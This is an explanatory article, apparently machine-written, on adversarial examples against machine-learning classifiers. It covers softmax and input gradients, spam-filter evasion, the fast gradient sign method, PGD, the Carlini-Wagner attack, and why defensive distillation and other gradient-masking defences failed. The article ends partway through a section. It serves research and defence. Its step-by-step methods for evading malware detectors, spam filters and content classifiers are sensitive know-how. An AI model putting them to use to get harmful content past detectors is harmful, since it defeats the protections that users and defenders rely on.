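# Adversarial examples, and how output probabilities let attackers follow a model's gradient

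## Background on classifiers, probabilities and gradients

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. A person looking at an altered photograph of a stop sign may still see a stop sign, while the model labels it a yield sign. Most of the research uses images because they are easy to alter and to check by eye, but the problem extends beyond them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists attackers who want a malware detector to pass a malicious file, a spam filter to pass spam, or an ad-blocker to mistake an advertisement for ordinary content. It also gives a reason to study adversarial examples even when there is no attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate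 search for the worst case might find it.

Many models return a probability for each possible answer as well as the answer itself. These probabilities are useful to honest users, but they also help attackers.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For a greyscale image, the list holds one number per pixel, its brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Nearly all research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, which pass this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the model's answer.

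Training sets the weights, using a large collection of examples that people have already labelled. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe the outcome as a map of the space of all inputs, divided into one region per class. The borders on this map only approximate the true ones, since the model has seen a limited number of examples, and attackers exploit the mismatch. Three public collections of images turn up again and again in the experiments:

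- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck.
- ImageNet: about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution.

Logits can be negative and can have any size, so they are awkward to read. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

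p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_i is the logit of class i, K is the number of classes, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose a road-sign classifier computes the logits 3 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit". Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, which sum to one apart from rounding.

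The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. If the sign really is a stop sign, the margin in logits is 3 − 2 = 1. The label flips when the margin falls below zero. Papers on attacks often reverse this quantity. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes an attack that works on the gap between the attacker's chosen class and the runner-up. Anyone can compute a margin from the probabilities alone, because softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to the exponential of the difference between their logits. Here, the natural logarithm of 0.705/0.259 recovers the margin of 1. Softmax discards only a constant, since adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

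### The loss and its two gradients

Training uses a single number to measure how wrong the model is on an example. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. For the stop sign, the loss is −ln 0.705 = 0.349. If the sign had been a yield sign, the loss would have been 1.349, and for a speed-limit sign, 3.349. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of one.

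A gradient is a list of rates: how fast one number changes as each of several others changes. The loss depends on the weights and on the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A toy classifier with only two pixels, a and b, is enough to show both:

- stop logit = 4a + 2b
- yield logit = a + 3b
- speed-limit logit = 2a − 2b

With a and b both at 0.5, the logits are again 3, 2 and 0. For cross-entropy with softmax, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit is the probability of that class, minus one if the class is the correct one. That gives −0.295 for stop, 0.259 for yield and 0.035 for speed limit.

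A weight of 4 connects pixel a to the stop logit. Because a is 0.5, raising this weight by a small amount raises the logit by half as much. The loss therefore changes at a rate of −0.295 × 0.5, or about −0.15. This rate is negative, so raising the weight slightly lowers the loss, and training increases the weight slightly. Training essentially consists of repeating this process for every weight over many examples.

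We can also hold the weights fixed and vary the pixels. Pixel a feeds all three logits, so the loss changes with it at a rate of −0.295 × 4 + 0.259 × 1 + 0.035 × 2, or about −0.85. The same sum for pixel b is about 0.12. These two numbers are the input gradient. Darkening pixel a by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.0085, and recomputing the example confirms that the loss rises from 0.349 to 0.358. An attacker can use the input gradient to increase the loss, much as training uses the weight gradient to reduce it.

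Real networks have millions of weights or more, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the rates together. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers, multiplying rates as in the sums above. Training needs the rates for the weights, but continuing the same calculation back to the first layer's inputs also gives the input gradient, with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Anyone who has a model's architecture and weights therefore also has its gradients, as *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks II* (Mądry, Weng and colleagues, 2018) points out.

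### Calibration, and who needs the probabilities

Softmax outputs always sum to one, but they may not match how often the model is correct. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

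In theory, training with cross-entropy should produce calibrated probabilities. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that with unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are exactly right. With limited data, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the loss by inflating its logits. In the road-sign example, multiplying all three logits by ten would cut the loss from 0.349 to less than 0.0001 without changing the predicted class. Guo and colleagues measured the resulting calibration error in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. It was 16.5%, almost all of it from overconfidence.

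*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes their remedy, temperature scaling, as the most widely deployed way to correct a network after training. It divides every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy on examples held out of training. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the road-sign probabilities become 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. The margin shrinks or grows but keeps its sign, and the order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 1.3%.

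Minderer and colleagues found that several newer image models were well calibrated without correction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a still later generation was underconfident. One of these models, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, the models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to correct overconfidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), underconfident models that classify brain scans needed a temperature of about 0.62. Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse, as Hekler and colleagues found for one model on badly corrupted images.

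Many applications need probabilities as well as labels. A content moderator can set a threshold and send the least confident decisions to a human reviewer. A hospital can do the same with scans, though Minderer and colleagues warn that skipping the physician because a model is confidently wrong could be disastrous. Probabilities also make it possible to combine evidence. A self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors when its camera gives an uncertain reading, and a speech recogniser can combine evidence from the audio with how likely each sentence is. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses calibrated confidence to decide when a smaller, cheaper model is good enough and when to call a larger one. If a service stops returning probabilities, its customers can no longer use them in these ways.

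### How large a change counts as small

An attacker who could change an image without limit could simply replace it with a picture of something else. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. To measure the change they use a norm, a rule that boils a list of differences down to one size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

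- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number in the input.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the count of pixels that changed, however much each one did.

A common budget is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. A pixel with a brightness of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values, and every pixel can change at once.

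Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.74 and the L-infinity distance is 0.031. Changing a single greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. The single-pixel change has the smaller L2 distance, but a viewer may well notice it sooner.

No norm matches human vision, and some attackers don't need to hide their changes from people. Someone writing malware can change any part of the program as long as it still runs and does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They defend them because they are precise, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Withstanding tiny changes is much weaker evidence that the model would withstand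 such an attacker.

A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within the budget. Finding the worst possible change exactly is usually too hard, so researchers use the best attack they have. The accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more inputs.

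### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, for instance "yield" for a stop sign. Sometimes attackers want errors in only one direction, as with malware, where they have little to gain from making a harmless program look malicious.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. The literature calls an attacker with complete knowledge of the model "white-box" and one without it "black-box", and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts up to four such grades. "Black-box" covers a lot of ground, however. It includes a customer who receives every probability from an online service and one who receives a single word. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial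 Attacks*, preferred to name attacks by the information they use, which gives three levels of direct access. For the two-pixel stop sign they look like this:

| Access | What the attacker obtains | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The weights, the logits (3, 2, 0) and the input gradient (−0.85, 0.12) | White-box, gradient-based |
| Score | The probabilities (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) | Black-box, score-based |
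| Label | "Stop" | Black-box, decision-based |

Real attackers rarely have full access, but researchers still test defences against attackers who do. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works and rely only on secrets that are easy to replace, such as a key. A defence that survives an attacker with full access should also survive one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

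A query is an input that an attacker sends to a model, together with the model's answer. Suppose the attacker darkens pixel a by 0.01 and queries the toy classifier again. The label is still "stop", but its probability has dropped from 0.705 to 0.699, so an attacker who can see the scores knows that darkening this pixel helps.

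## Small changes that fool a classifier, 2004 to 2017

Research on adversarial examples began with spam filters, about ten years before researchers moved on to photographs. Many filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of a message's words and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a filter is a linear classifier because its score is a weighted sum of its inputs.

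### Getting spam past a filter

Spammers padded messages with innocent words to try to lower the messages' spam scores, and experts disagreed about whether this could work. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are ones spammers can't know, such as the names of a person's friends. John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the POPFile filter, tested the idea and presented his results at a 2004 conference. Random words were nearly useless. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that only 0.04% of the padded messages got through.

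His second attack used feedback. Each message contained a remote image that loaded when the recipient opened it, so the sender knew the message had arrived. Graham-Cumming used this to train a second filter on the random words he had added. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter, and he had found them without needing to see inside it. Few spammers would go to this trouble for one inbox, and blocking remote images stops the attack.

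In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message costs the spammer something and lowers the message's score by a known amount. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, which they called the "minimum cost camouflage". Suppose a message is 2.0 over the threshold, and the spammer can add "thesis" (which lowers the score by 1.2), "seminar" (0.9) or "Tuesday" (0.4) at the same cost each. The cheapest disguise is to add "thesis" and "seminar", which together lower the score by 2.1. If even the cheapest disguise costs more than the spam would earn, the spammer leaves the message unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues also worked out the filter's best response to this strategy, and in their experiments a filter designed for it greatly outperformed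 an ordinary one.

That analysis assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and asked instead how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers and demonstrated them on spam data. In another study from the same year, which Graham-Cumming summarises, they found that words typical of legitimate mail helped spam get through, while random words did not. Regularly retraining the filter defeated all of their attacks.

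### Following the gradient of a nonlinear classifier

By 2010, the weakness of linear classifiers was well known among security researchers. An attacker can change the words with the largest weights first. Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer, because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so an attacker has no fixed list of weights to exploit. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts a result that seemed to support this. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as aggressively as they could, but only 0.025% of the malicious files escaped detection.

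Their attack suited linear classifiers, but against a nonlinear one, an attacker needs the gradient of the score at the current point. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used this gradient in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017). Their attack starts from a malicious input, computes the gradient and takes a small step that lowers the "malicious" score. If the total change exceeds a set limit, the attack moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats these steps until the score stops improving.

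Biggio and colleagues first tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack turned a 3 into an image that the classifier reliably labelled a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. They then attacked malware detectors that count keywords in a PDF file. Deleting content from a PDF can break it, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Nonlinear support vector machines, a common type of classifier at the time, were somewhat harder to evade but still vulnerable.

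Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. For most malicious files the gradient was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps without evading the network. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate files. This moved the files through the regions where the gradient was close to zero, and the attack evaded the networks far more often.

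### An unexpected result with images

The other discovery of 2013 came from research into what image classifiers had learned, and had little to do with security. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected significant changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead, the altered images looked almost identical to the originals. The team named them "adversarial examples".

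Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they searched for a change r that minimises

c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, target class)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The second term pushes the image towards the wrong answer and the first keeps the change small. The constant c sets the balance between them. They solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c, using a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS, and kept a solution with a small change that still fooled the network.

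This worked on every image they tried and on every network they studied. One of these networks, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". On MNIST digits, the changes did far more damage than random noise. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

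Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled other networks surprisingly often. In one test, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

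They had no firm explanation but suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Such pockets would be near almost every image but so small that test images would rarely fall in one. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples.

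### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite: the networks were too linear. Their argument begins with a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs:

w·x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

An attacker may change each input by at most ε. If the weight w_i is positive, raising x_i by ε increases the score by ε × w_i. If the weight is negative, lowering x_i by ε increases it by ε × |w_i|. The inputs contribute separately, so the attacker can make the best choice for each one. The change that raises the score most is therefore ε × sign(w), where sign(w) is +1 for each positive weight and −1 for each negative one. Altogether the score rises by

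ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 inputs. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and the budget is 8/255, changing one input can move the score by at most about 0.00003. But the absolute values of the weights add up to 150.528, so changing all the inputs together can move the score by about 4.7. If the score is the margin between two classes, this can lower the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 47%.

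Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If the attacker raises or lowers each input by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel out. The total is typically about ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which here is 0.012. The deliberate change has 388 times the effect. This gap widens with the size of the image, because the effect of the deliberate change grows with the number of inputs, while the effect of the random change grows only with the square root of that number. This explains why a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail against a nearly invisible deliberate change.

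### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers design them to behave in nearly linear ways because this makes them easier to train. For a small change η to an image x, the loss is approximately

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g·η

where g is the input gradient. The first term on the right is fixed. The second is a weighted sum of the changes, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the attacker's best move:

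x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one pass of backpropagation, while the search that Szegedy and colleagues used computes the gradient many times. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong class and subtracts the sign of its gradient instead of adding it.

For the two-pixel stop sign, the input gradient was −0.85 for pixel a and 0.12 for pixel b. The method darkens a and brightens b by the full budget, even though the loss is much less sensitive to b. With a budget of 0.1, the pixels become 0.4 and 0.6, and the margin between "stop" and "yield" falls from 1 to 0.6. The label flips only when the budget exceeds 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. An attacker who can alter 150,528 inputs instead of two can flip a label with a much smaller change to each.

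Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear model with a softmax output and on two maxout networks, a type of neural network popular at the time.

| Model | Images | Budget | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

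The networks were usually wrong and very confident, so rejecting uncertain answers would not have caught these errors. The budgets were large, however. A change of 0.25 to every pixel is easy to see, although people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixels, so it isn't directly comparable with budgets such as 8/255. On ImageNet, a change of only 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, made a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

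### What counted against the early explanations

Linear classifiers can be fooled too, although they should be immune if nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled several, and the linear model in the table made more errors than either of the networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it made errors only 1.6% of the time. The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.25, raised this to 99%. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the worst possible change within the budget exactly, rather than approximating it.

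Overfitting does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, whereas models that had memorised accidental details of different training images should make unrelated mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights will often line up with another's. A group of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples, although combining their outputs should have helped if each network had its own quirks.

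"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) tested whether adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets by moving a single image step by step in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The logits rose and fell almost linearly, and once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range. Adversarial examples seem to fill broad regions that an attacker can reach from many starting points if the direction is roughly right.

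Further evidence came from radial basis function networks, which are highly nonlinear and give confident answers only near patterns they have learned. The fast gradient sign method still fooled such a network on 55.4% of MNIST digits, but the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. These networks do not generalise well, however, and the deeper versions that the researchers trained did badly even on their training images. The researchers concluded that there is a tension between making a model easy to train and making it hard to fool.

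Linear models fail too, which is strong evidence that nonlinearity is not a necessary cause. This evidence does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, and later explanations involve the training data as well as the model.

### Taking many small steps

A single step works only as well as the straight-line approximation it relies on. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, the fast gradient sign method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255, so a budget 16 times as large made little difference. The gradient gives the slope at the original image, and the slope may be quite different after a long step.

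Alexey Kurakin and colleagues introduced a simple improvement in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Their attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Researchers now usually call this kind of attack projected gradient descent, or PGD, although an untargeted version climbs the loss instead of descending it. For an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

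1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every input by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any input that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any input outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

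With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with an original brightness of 120 reaches 128 after four rounds if its gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign because other pixels have moved, the pixel can go back down. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it can't make this correction. With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε whenever it is longer than that. Attackers often run the procedure from several random starting points and keep the best result, since any single run can get stuck.

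Carlini and Wagner compared the single-step and iterated methods on targeted attacks, letting each change the image as much as it needed to. On ImageNet, the single-step method made the classifier output a randomly chosen class for 2% of images, while the iterated method did so for 99%. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors had already combined gradient steps with a projection. Biggio and Roli list this technique among several findings that deep learning researchers rediscovered independently.

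*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tied PGD closely to defence by describing robustness as a problem with two levels. The attacker looks for the change within the budget that maximises the loss, and training adjusts the weights to minimise that worst-case loss. PGD is a practical way to approximate the attacker's worst-case change, and the examples it produces are used in adversarial training.

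### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD does as much damage as it can within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner returned to the question that Szegedy and colleagues had asked, namely how small a change can produce a chosen wrong answer. Their L2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second measures how far the image still is from the target class t:

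f(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label the two-pixel stop sign "yield". The "stop" logit is 3 and the "yield" logit is 2, so f starts at 1. With κ set to zero, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and from there the attack only minimizes the size of the change. The smallest L2 change that produces a tie darkens pixel a by 0.3 and brightens b by 0.1, and a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label. This attack changes the more influential pixel more, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes both equally.

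A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target class leads by that margin. A real attacker may prefer this to the smallest possible change, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. A file that barely passes a malware detector will be caught if the defender tightens the threshold slightly, so an attacker would rather make the largest change allowed and pass by a wider margin.

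The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), where tanh is a smooth function that always lies between −1 and 1, so the optimisation can vary v freely without producing an invalid brightness. The attack also tries different values of c, because a value that is too small leaves the label unchanged and one that is too large produces a bigger change than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f, some using probabilities and others logits. Two used the same formula, the gap between the strongest other class and the target, but one computed it from probabilities and the other from logits. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixels within range.

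This happens because the softmax makes the probability of every other class tiny when a network is very confident, so that probability hardly changes when the image does. For example, if the correct class leads another class by 14 in logits, the other class has a probability of about one in a million. Raising the other class's logit by 0.1 adds only about one ten-millionth to its probability, but narrows the gap in logits by 0.1.

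This makes it impossible to choose a good value of c. For one objective based on the softmax output, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half near the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when it makes the search favour the target class over keeping the change small. Logits change almost in proportion to the distance travelled, so one value of c works throughout. In extreme cases, a computer also rounds the tiny probabilities and their gradients to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Defensive distillation had this effect, but the logit-based attack defeated it.

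The problem is only with using raw probabilities as the objective, since their logarithms still give the margin if the attacker receives enough digits.

Carlini and Wagner also built versions for the L0 and L-infinity norms. On ordinary networks, all three attacks succeeded on every image they tried. The L2 and L0 versions needed changes a tenth to a half as large as those of the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, they could produce any label they chose by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value. The L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

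### Printed images and road signs

Adversarial examples can also work in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to an ImageNet classifier, which still misclassified a significant fraction of them. Other researchers altered a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign, and 3D-printed a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Some recent attacks on vehicles use conspicuous patterns and target systems other than classifiers. The University of Florida reported in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that Sara Rampazzi and colleagues projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system that judged distance with two cameras underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough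 to trigger automatic braking. Rampazzi warned that ordinary repeated patterns, such as the stripes of a fence, can cause the same error without an attacker.

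## Defences that hid the gradient inside the model, since 2015

Most of the attacks described so far follow the input gradient, so one way to stop them is to leave no gradient to follow. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues' attack on neural malware detectors stalled because the gradients happened to be near zero. From 2015, researchers published a series of defences that had the same effect, often unintentionally. Many looked strong against existing attacks but failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

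### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. The large network labels the training images with its probabilities, and the small network is trained on those probabilities instead of the original labels. The probabilities contain more information than the labels. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", so the small network can learn that the two digits look alike.

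Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted this procedure to make a network harder to attack. In their version, called defensive distillation, both networks are the same size:

1. Train a network as usual, but divide its logits by a high temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities, still at temperature T.
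3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, with the recorded probabilities as labels and the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

If the logits stay the same, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

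They tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, up to 112 of the 784 in an MNIST digit. For each of 100 images, the attacker tried to make the model give each of the nine wrong answers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
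| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. It also shrank the model's gradients. At a temperature of 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

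### Why the gradient disappeared

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence that same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They slightly modified a standard attack, mainly by shrinking the logits before the softmax. The attack produced the wrong answer they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

Their longer paper the following month explained what had gone wrong. Training still pushes the network to give the correct class a high probability, so the network learns logits about T times as large, which offsets the division by the temperature T. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found that the total averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100.

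To give its usual probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 at a temperature of 100, the road-sign classifier would need logits of 300, 200 and 0. At a temperature of 1, these logits give "stop" a probability within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds this probability to exactly 1. The loss is then zero, and the gradient is zero or too small to use.

But multiplying every logit by 100 does not move the border between "stop" and "yield". An attacker who darkens pixel a and brightens pixel b by slightly more than 0.25 still flips the label. Distillation affects a network's gradient in the same way as this multiplication, although a distilled network is not an exact scaled-up copy of an ordinary one.

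Carlini and Wagner's attacks use the logits directly, so the rounding does not affect them. All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, for distilled networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the average L2 change needed for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation with the size of the change (−0.05).

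Other attacks failed on distilled networks for reasons that had little to do with robustness. One version of the few-pixels attack used logits, so it had a gradient, but it treated every logit as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of a very unlikely class by 15, the attack did not change the pixel. Distillation magnified such differences, which made the attack fail. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax fixed the L-BFGS attack that Szegedy and colleagues had used, but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

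### Gradient masking

Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence makes the model's gradient useless to an attacker but the same adversarial examples still fool the model. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives defensive distillation as an example, and adds that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to address its numerical problems.

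An attacker can get around masking by repairing the gradient, but may not need the defended model's gradient at all. Carlini and Wagner also attacked an ordinary MNIST network and tried the resulting images on a distilled one. They raised κ, which sets how far the target class must lead the others in their attack, so that the ordinary network was confidently wrong. With κ at 40, nearly all the images also fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, a κ of about 20 was enough. They recommended this transfer test for any new defence because it works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

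### Obfuscated gradients

Many later defences passed tests against strong iterated attacks such as PGD, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted several for 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of these that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

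They found three ways in which a defence can obfuscate its gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding, where the output stays flat and then jumps.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which repeated multiplication makes the rates tiny or huge.

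Thermometer encoding shatters the gradient by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 gives the same row, so the gradient there is zero. At 0.71, the seventh digit switches to one.

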